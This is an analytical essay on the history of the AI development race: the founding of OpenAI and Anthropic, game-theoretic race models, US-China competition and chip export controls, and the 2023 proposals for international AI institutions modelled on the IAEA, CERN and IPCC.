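OpenAI was competing for staff before it opened. On the day of its launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be "really bad news". In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this is enmity close to 1. OpenAI therefore added a team and a good deal of enmity to the race, and in the model each usually raises the risk.

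In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in court documents warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to building AI, because "open" meant that everyone should benefit from the results. His answer was a reasonable reply to the worry that a reckless group might copy OpenAI's work, but it did not address the worry that OpenAI would speed up the race.

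#### From one feared dictator to another

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to have the best AI results every year, expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Donations were unlikely to pay for this, so the founders discussed a for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half the shares and initial control.

Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, objected that September. They reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, but pointed out that the proposed company would let Musk become a dictator too if he chose. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until its founders firmly committed to staying.

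In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that OpenAI was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". In the same email he proposed a massive data center and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. Musk left OpenAI's board in February. In its Charter, a few months after this exchange, OpenAI promised to stop competing under certain conditions.

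The founders considered slowing AI down, but only by slowing a rival. AIChief quotes a message in which Shivon Zilis, an adviser to both Musk and OpenAI, urged Musk to find a way to "slow or alter" Demis Hassabis's path. Musk doubted that he could. Trial exhibits quoted by PC Gamer show that by December 2018 he was writing that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis".

OpenAI began as a nonprofit alternative to profit-seeking laboratories. By its own account, it raised under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from all other donors as a nonprofit (Fortune, 2024). To keep up with those laboratories it needed investors, and in 2019 it created a for-profit company, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The company's first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in.

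#### The 2026 trial

Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023 and later sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. At the trial in spring 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, he testified that he had wanted OpenAI to be a "counterpoint" to Google, which then had most of the money, computers and talent. He said OpenAI exists because of an argument he had with Google co-founder Larry Page. In Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk says that Page thought human extinction would be fine if AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for objecting.

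Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. Out of the jury's hearing, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. Self-interest probably explains some of his conduct, but he did not invent his fear of DeepMind for the lawsuit, since he expressed it privately and repeatedly in 2016.

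According to PC Gamer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that leaders of AI companies had told him they were in a race they could not leave. If so, people who had entered the race partly to influence it felt they could no longer stop.

On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Fortune (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, DW reported. Musk said he would appeal. The judge had told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. The case produced valuable documents and sworn testimony, but it did not determine whether OpenAI's founders had made the race more dangerous.

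### Anthropic: the race to the top

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he and several colleagues left. They founded Anthropic in 2021. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of his reasoning. He wrote it after several years of success, so it is weaker evidence than an email from the time, but it shows how the argument had changed since 2015.

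Amodei began working on AI in 2014, hoping it would speed up medical research. He soon came to believe that it was also dangerous, and wondered whether he should work on it at all. He decided that the danger depended on how developers trained, tested and released their systems, so if many groups could build powerful AI, a careful one might reduce the risk from all of them.

Amodei wants this to happen through what he calls a "Race to the Top". A company publishes its safety methods so that others can use them. Its responsible practices attract good staff, which encourages competitors to copy the practices. It also publishes what it learns about risks, so that governments and the public can oversee the industry better. Amodei stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

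Amodei's race to the top differs from the argument in Altman's 2015 email, which was about who would build AGI first, because a company can do some good without winning. A company still has a reason to be near the front, since Amodei acknowledges that a leader has more influence over the others. He also acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, though by September 2026 he was calling for a slower pace.

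His best example comes from hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This seems plausible, but recruits also like to work on the best models. A company that loses them for that reason will try to build better models sooner, so the effect of competition for staff on safety depends on what the staff care about.

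Anthropic also argued on technical grounds that safety researchers need powerful models to study. This justifies giving researchers access to such models more clearly than it justifies founding another company, because they could in principle study a competitor's models. A separate company makes sense if competitors refuse access, or if researchers need to control the training itself. Even then, the argument supports building a frontier model and then pausing to study it, which will be hard for a company that depends on investors and customers.

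### Why so few people tried to slow AI down

The movement also supplied money and staff. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. That September, Zilis told Musk that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and might offer more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round. Donors could hope to gain influence over safety this way, but their money also helped the companies compete.

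In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who had run the reading group on Bostrom's book, complained that people who feared extinction had spent years on the hard task of designing a perfectly safe superintelligence but thought it hopeless to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She allowed that she had seen only her own part of a large community, and that people already tried to avoid speeding AI up and sometimes discussed slowing it at a later stage.

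The blogger Scott Alexander had collected reasons for this reluctance. If safety advocates slowed American research, developers elsewhere would win. Criticising AI companies would mostly discourage the careful ones, and would also offend industry friends whose goodwill the advocates needed. All three reasons assume that the race will continue and that it matters a great deal who is ahead.

#### Grace's race games

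Grace questioned whether this was really a race that anyone should want to join. In her simplest game, two players can each build a weapon at a cost of 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Building is always better. She then supposed that if anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything. These are one player's average payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
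|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

If you build alone, you gain 9 units half the time and lose 11 the other half, for an average of −1. You now do better by doing whatever your rival does. With the same costs and prizes, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never better if it is above 90%.

Grace was clear that she had made the numbers up, and the result depends heavily on how bad it would be for the other side to win. She counted losing to a rival as a loss of 10 units, the same as extinction. If it were a loss of only 2, a side whose rival builds would do better to hold back once the chance of disaster passed 50%, rather than 90%.

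The game also creates a difficulty for Grace, because she cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5–10%, well within the range where building is always better. She answered with a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, the chance of extinction from unaligned AI is only 7%, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. The other player's best choice is still to work only on safety, even though it then has no chance of winning, because half of its safety work also protects the rival's system. The result depends heavily on that assumption. As Grace's friends objected, the rival might ignore the research, or might win and then impose worse values on everyone.

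Other critics thought campaigning would fail and turn AI researchers against safety advocates. Grace replied that many researchers already considered AI dangerous, and that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and geoengineering, without a world government forcing them to. Another objection is that chips would keep improving during a delay, so progress might be more sudden when it resumed. Grace argued that people had dismissed the idea of a slowdown before examining it, and the OpenAI emails support this well. She did not claim to have settled whether a slowdown would work.

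### Would others have built it anyway?

The usual defence of these founders is that AGI research would have gone ahead without them, and there is good evidence that some of it would have. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, sent Musk figures that someone else had compiled on submissions to a leading AI conference. By that count, Google had submitted 83 papers and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Google had the money, chips and staff to continue. But this doesn't show how quickly it would have moved without a well-funded competitor, and a few extra years could matter a great deal if safety research needs time.

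OpenAI directly helped its competitor DeepMind in at least one case. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to train simulated bodies to run and jump. Karpathy later warned that a laboratory too small to compete with Google might "be making things worse" by publishing its research, since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

These companies also produced important safety methods. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, published a way to train AI systems by asking people which of two behaviors they preferred. Developers later used this method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. It also made chatbots much more useful to customers, so it probably both improved safety and intensified the race.

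Google's internal budgets and plans from before and after December 2015 would help show how much OpenAI's founding changed Google's pace. So would a study of how long independent groups took to reach the same results. If they were usually only months behind, the new companies did little to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. Good evidence for the race to the top would be dated records from Anthropic's competitors showing that they adopted a practice because Anthropic had, not because a government or customer asked for it.

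On present evidence, the charge is strongest against OpenAI, whose founders explicitly set out to beat Google and were soon competing for staff and chips. DeepMind took early help from people concerned about AI risk, but there is little sign that its founders set out to beat anyone. Anthropic did not start the race, which was already under way when it joined, though Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds it up. It is hardest to estimate what the same people could have achieved if they had spent those years and that money trying to persuade Google and everyone else to slow down.

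## International relations scholars and the first official race strategy, 2017 to 2022

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. More than 280 million people watched, most of them Chinese, according to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. Until then, the race to build advanced AI had mostly worried a few companies and the researchers around them. Over the next eighteen months, China published a national plan for AI, Russian president Vladimir Putin said the leader in AI would rule the world, and scholars of war and diplomacy began to ask whether states were racing too.

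### What China's plan aimed for

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) used his own translations of Chinese documents to explain the plan to English-speaking readers. Two professors who had advised on the plan called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The month after the match, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what it implied for command and decision-making.

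AlphaGo was probably one cause of the plan, since it came first and people involved in the drafting cited it as a cause. But much of the plan was older. Ding traces important elements to a 2006 science program, and China's armed forces had begun to invest more in AI after the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy in 2014. AlphaGo's second famous match, against the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, came too late to have prompted the government's push, because the government had already made AI a national "megaproject" that February.

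American policy also influenced the plan. Some analysts saw similarities to three Obama administration reports on AI, the first published in October 2016. If they are right, China was partly copying American documents, and Americans then saw the plan as a challenge. Ding warns, however, that people easily assume a foreign government reacts to events as their own would.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan in July 2017. It set three stages:

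| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep up with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some fields | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's "primary" center of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

The money columns show gross output, which is everything an industry sells, including sales to other industries. One estimate put China's core AI industry at about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the first target meant tenfold growth in three years. The 2030 target for the core industry was about $150 billion.

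These goals are for an industry and do not include AGI, but the plan was openly competitive. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the plan's aim to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI, and notes that the plan attributed China's lag partly to a lack of high-end chips.

Ding thought Americans misread both the plan and the country. Ministries, companies and local governments were pursuing their own interests, and the State Council had given fifteen offices a role in carrying out the plan. He also built an index of national AI potential based on chips, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, and for the two countries to tie, data would have had to count more than four times as much as each of the other factors. Ding called the index a first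 cut because he had to rely on whatever he could measure in both countries.

### Scholars dispute the arms-race comparison

In September 2017 Putin said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperation by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), quoted this alongside a line in the Chinese plan about building a "first-mover advantage". *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, an essay by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding in *Foreign Affairs*, reported that a Google search for "AI arms race" found fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by November 2018.

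Political scientists had studied arms races for decades, and some doubted that competition over AI was one. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to the combustion engine and electricity, which are enabling technologies that make many other things possible and are not themselves weapons. He considered mainly narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and used research on past military innovations to ask whom it would strengthen.

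*The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treated AI as a technology like electricity, which countries can compete to use without any obvious finishing line. It concluded that there would be many AI arms races rather than a single contest between America and China, with no clear line between civilian and military uses. But it opened by announcing that an AI arms race was coming, and a hurried reader would probably have remembered that.

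The political scientist Allan Dafoe was more concerned with advanced AI. His *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), written at Oxford, connected the dangers Bostrom had described to the ordinary problems of international politics. For example, a state might prefer to move at a careful pace but be unable to prove to others that it was doing so. Scholars had studied similar problems during the Cold War. A reading list that Zwetsloot (2018) compiled for newcomers to the field included work on bargaining, verification, signaling, deterrence and the balance between offence and defence.

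Horowitz and Dafoe were therefore writing about different technologies. Horowitz's comparison is a good reason to doubt that a lead in image recognition or drone software will bring lasting dominance. It applies much less to superintelligence, which might improve itself and put its owner far ahead before anyone else could adopt it.

In a review of *AI Superpowers* by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding used evidence about China to object to the arms-race label. Lee predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI, and called China the "Saudi Arabia of data". The reviewers replied that oil is useful almost anywhere, but records of what Chinese shoppers buy are not much help in building a better missile. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, struggled even to combine data from its own departments.

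They also doubted that Chinese state spending was as effective as official announcements suggested. A semiconductor fund that American analysts had described as worth $150 billion had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung's chip business spent nearly $27 billion in 2017 alone. They thought exaggerating China's strength could push governments into deploying accident-prone weapons or spreading dangerous technology by mistake. They did not oppose competition, however, and wanted Washington to fund basic research and prevent illicit technology transfer.

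### How talk of a race can start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. A real race could make conflict more likely and lead developers to cut corners on safety. Rhetoric can do harm even when nobody is racing yet, because people who believe in a race have less patience for anything that slows them down. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up this argument and added that the rhetoric turns AI research from a shared global project into a fierce competition.

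*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a later paper on superintelligence, helps to show how rhetoric could have this effect. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. People often use these assumptions to justify racing, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. The risks they describe include harm to liberal democracy as well as the more familiar ones of war and loss of control. If so, states face a trust dilemma, because each would hold back only if it trusted the other to do the same.

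The game from the first section shows how much trust they would need. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that holds back alone gets 0. Let *x* be the payoff for racing alone, and let *p* be the probability, in one state's estimate, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth *xp* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when

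*p* > 2/(5 − *x*).

If racing alone has a payoff of 4, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing however much it trusts its rival. If the payoff is 2.5, cooperating is better only if the state is more than 80% sure that its rival will cooperate too. If the payoff is only 1, because of the danger of war or loss of control, the threshold falls to 50%.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 1 and each state is 60% confident that the other will hold back. Both hold back. Then a year of speeches about winning the AI race lowers that confidence to 40%, and both start racing, although neither their aims nor the technology has changed. Inspections could restore confidence if both sides were holding back. But if an inspector found a secret project, the race would start at once, so better information does not always make a race less likely.

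The payoffs are invented, and the argument holds only if both governments believe that racing alone is dangerous. A government that expects to control its superintelligence, and doubts that anyone would attack to stop it, may still give racing alone a payoff of 4, in which case the other government would be wrong to trust it. So what leaders in Beijing and Washington believe about advanced AI matters a great deal, and before 2022 few of them had said anything about it in public.

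### The commission and the chip controls

American politicians were already describing AI as a race. At a Democratic presidential debate in 2019, Andrew Yang said the United States was potentially losing the AI arms race to China. Pascal and Hwang (2019), who reported the remark, recommended a mixture of competition and cooperation. Companies used the race argument too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators in 2018 after a privacy scandal, warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

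Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had predicted in 2017 that China would catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. In its final report, in 2021, the commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, the commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

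The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. *Competition or Cooperation?*, an article arguing against an AI arms race, points out that the commission also wanted Washington to engage with China and Russia on controlling military uses of AI. This is close to leading first and negotiating from strength, although the commission was thinking mainly of military and economic power, not of an uncontrollable superintelligence.

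In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that for some technologies a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough, and that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible". This made dominance official policy, at least for chips. Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department issued the rules to put the policy into effect.

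The rules required a licence to sell China any chip that met two thresholds. One was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. The other was a processing power score of at least 4,800, which the department calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992. It also met the data threshold. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version that exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

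The rules also restricted equipment and American assistance for Chinese factories making advanced chips. Five years earlier, China's own plan had acknowledged that the country's dependence on foreign chips was a weakness. The Commerce Department said it imposed the controls because China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and carry out human rights abuses. It did not cite the danger that China might build superintelligence first.

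Some of the officials involved may have had that danger in mind. Transformer, citing a report in *Wired*, traces much of the work on the controls to people who had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission. Transformer says that fear of a rival reaching AGI first was part of the motive. But it also says that senior officials became much more worried about AGI after ChatGPT was released, a month after the controls, so that later worry cannot explain the original decision. The US government had also used chip controls against the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and 2020, so officials did not need a new theory about AI to think of them.

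### Does it matter who is first?

Controls on the best chips make most sense if the country that invents the best AI gains the most from it. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expected first-mover advantages to be limited in most uses of AI, because many companies and countries would be working on a technology with many applications. He also thought military uses might require more organisational change than established armed forces would be comfortable with.

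Ding turned a similar idea into a theory of how great powers rise. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that countries gain the advantage by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, which takes many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. In the late twentieth century, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But the United States was better at using computers across its economy, and Japan did not overtake it.

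If Ding's theory is right, a government should worry less about which laboratory has the best model this year and more about whether hospitals, factories and small firms can use AI. A lead of a few months would seldom be decisive. Supporters of dominance can reply that recursive self-improvement has no precedent in the history of electricity or computers. If AI systems could do the engineering themselves, a country might not need decades to train people before it could use its inventions. Ding's theory has the better historical evidence so far, but all of it comes from technologies that could not improve themselves.

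### Was China racing to superintelligence?

The earliest known claim of a Chinese AGI project dates from 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

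Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned with Cave about race rhetoric, went much further in 2025, concluding that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage with the same argument, including the point that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In his earlier paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh had accepted that race rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambitions for global leadership. The two positions are compatible because a country can want the world's largest AI industry without trying to build superintelligence. However, Americans often treated evidence of the first goal as proof of the second.

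China's public actions mostly support him. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made it a national priority. A Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo said much the same, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in China's AI+ Initiative, which is mainly about getting industries to use AI. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China said only that it would "explore development paths" for general AI. The government had also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require.

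Chinese companies are a partial exception. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have had far less money. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from private investors and its share offering, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think a system would first need to act in the physical world.

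This evidence has several weaknesses. Ó hÉigeartaigh was involved in much of it, including the research behind the Transformer article, so the findings are not fully independent. The Chinese government also makes policy in private, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that scholars have to infer its intentions from public statements and rule changes.

A lack of chips may also explain part of China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would not make sense for Chinese laboratories, which had fewer advanced chips and less capital. Supporters of export controls could reasonably say that China was not racing because the controls had made it too hard. But the controls cannot explain why China's 2017 plan set no AGI target, because they came five years later. For the years before 2022, there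 is good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI but little that it was racing to superintelligence. After that, it is harder to tell whether China chose not to race or was unable to.

### What scholars did to the race framing

Scholars corrected many of the factual errors behind the race framing but had less success changing policy. Ding's index showed China well behind in 2018, yet Schmidt's commission still built its recommendations around the danger of losing. This was partly because most critics objected to the word "race" more than to the competition. Zwetsloot and colleagues wanted to protect American technology, and an official could agree with their whole essay and still support chip controls.

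Their field also supplied expertise and staff for the competition. Zwetsloot and Toner both went to work at CSET, where some of the people behind the controls had also worked. CSET's researchers studied supply chains and talent in detail, and such research can make a restriction more effective whether or not the restriction is wise. The overlap in careers does not show that they caused the policy, or that anyone's research changed an official's mind. Drafts and internal memos from 2021 and 2022 would be much better evidence.

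Scholars probably led governments to take the idea of a contest more seriously overall, even though their published work made the idea more accurate. Among later research, the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues treats an AGI race as a serious subject for security policy. It proposes an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses because traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. A 2026 essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, whose contributors include the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman, argues instead that the idea of a race for supremacy hides how AI actually develops.

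## Company leaders ask for international institutions, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Within weeks, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training stronger systems. The leaders of the main AI companies did not sign it, but over the next few months several of them asked for international institutions to oversee advanced AI. They based their proposals on three existing bodies: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear facilities; CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

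### Altman in Washington and Beijing

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licenses and tests for AI models above some threshold of capability. Senator Dick Durbin objected that an American agency would have no authority over AI from abroad. Altman agreed that the world needed "something global". He admitted that the idea sounded naive but named the IAEA as a precedent, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing.

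Altman thought it could work because few companies made the necessary chips and the United States had power over them. Washington could therefore set standards that other countries would have to follow. This would be cooperation based on American leverage, and Altman also told the senators that US leadership was "critical" if AI was to reflect democratic values. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) later developed a similar idea in more detail. It proposed that countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation, and predicted that such institutions would take years or decades to build.

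In May and June, Altman led an OpenAI team to 25 cities (OpenAI, *Insights from global conversations*, 2023). On June 10 he spoke by video to a conference in Beijing. He said that China had some of the world's best AI researchers and that solving alignment would require "the best minds from around the world". Zheng reported in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety* that Altman wanted China to play a key role in setting safeguards. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted his call for cooperation to "build global trust".

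Researchers could act on much of this appeal without waiting for a treaty. The appeal was also a change of tone for Altman, who had reportedly warned in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". The audience may explain some of the difference, since he had stressed American leadership to the Senate three weeks earlier.

Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, gave a keynote at the same conference. He led China's delegation to the Bletchley summit that November, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. Chinese officials and Western company leaders were therefore already attending the same meetings, but this doesn't show that Altman's speech influenced Beijing.

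### An atomic energy agency for AI

Six days after the Senate hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (OpenAI, 2023). They wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

OpenAI's leaders wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much frontier capability could grow each year. A yearly limit is close to what Amodei called pacing in 2026. It would need a number and a way to measure capability, but OpenAI did not suggest either.

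They also expected the world to need "something like an IAEA", with authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies could start by adopting some of the requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them.

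The IAEA mostly checks declarations. A country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure the material and use seals and cameras to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. If the figures do not match, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council. In an AI version, a developer might declare its large training runs, and inspectors would compare the declaration with the chips in its data centers and the electricity they use.

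The IAEA is an imperfect model for an AI agency. It cannot forbid a country from opening a power station, so an agency that restricted the deployment of AI would need more authority than the IAEA has. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not require the five recognized nuclear powers to open their weapons programs to inspectors. An AI agency with a similar exemption for the leading countries would not inspect the most advanced systems.

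AI also gets cheaper far faster than nuclear material does. Research published in 2022 and 2023 implied that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost $10 million in 2025 and $1 million in 2027. An agency that looked only for $100 million projects would soon overlook models as capable as those it was created to control. If it lowered the threshold, it would have many more sites to inspect. A thief can also copy a trained model, which nobody can do with uranium.

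OpenAI cited falling costs in arguing against a halt, which it thought would require "something like a global surveillance regime". Falling costs would also eventually make the work of the agency it proposed harder. The best reply is that an inspector can still do a lot of good by watching only the largest projects, because the newest capabilities usually appear there first. That would give the world some time to prepare before others could build systems with the same capabilities cheaply.

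Even good inspections do not force a country to comply. Quartz pointed out that North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors and left the agency in 1994. It also cited the agency's head, who said in 2019 that budget cuts had made it hard to keep up with inspections. A commentary from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the IAEA model had already failed. That claim seems too strong, since most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not, though the IAEA is only one reason.

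OpenAI wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects from licenses and audits if their models fell below a "significant capability threshold". It thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the proposed agency would not have regulated GPT-4.

### A laboratory and a scientific panel

At the Senate hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, suggested an international body like CERN to work on AI safety. In October, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* that he would start with something like the IPCC, then add a CERN for safety research, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems.

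At CERN, governments share the cost of machines that none of them would want to pay for alone, and physicists from many countries publish what they find. An AI version would give safety researchers chips, engineers and access to powerful models. But frontier models, unlike particle collisions, have commercial and military value, so companies would be reluctant to let outsiders study their best models closely, and governments would worry about spies. In 2024 Hassabis favored a more ambitious CERN-like project for the last few years of work on AGI itself, which would mean merging the competitors' main work as well as their safety research.

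The IPCC comparison came mainly from Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now ran a rival company, Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, an investor in Inflection. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) argued that politicians did not yet understand what they were trying to regulate. They proposed an independent panel of experts to tell politicians which models existed, what those models could do and where they might be in three years. Like the IPCC, the panel would gather evidence without doing its own research or proposing policies.

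Eight days later, Amodei and four others joined them in a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). They proposed a panel with a stable budget and members from around the world. It would avoid acquiring regulatory authority and would protect intellectual property so that companies would feel comfortable sharing detailed information.

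But climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, while a few companies hold much of the evidence about frontier AI. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped a trusted panel would create an expectation of openness before any law required it. If a company refused to share information, the panel would have to rely on what was public. Speed is another problem. The IPCC takes five years or more to complete each full assessment, and in 2023 an AI model could be out of date within a year.

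Some people objected even to a panel without powers. In *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, said that Schmidt's idea would be a "historic mistake" and that the IPCC's reports had attracted wide criticism. He worried about the regulations that might follow from the panel's findings.

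The panel would not have required anyone to give up a lead, so Schmidt could support it without abandoning his commission's goal of keeping the United States ahead of China in chips.

### Four institutions and their obstacles

Researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, helped write the most careful study of these ideas in 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper groups the tasks an international body might take on into four possible institutions.

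| Institution | Existing models | What it would do | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Build scientific agreement on risks and opportunities | Little research to draw on; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | IAEA; the UN's civil aviation agency | Set safety standards, help countries adopt them, perhaps check compliance | Slow standard-setting; persuading states to join; deciding which AI to cover |
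| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Buy or build advanced AI and give more countries access to it | Spreading dangerous technology; poor infrastructure and training |
| AI Safety Project | CERN | Bring researchers together to work on safety | Access to models; taking safety researchers away from companies |

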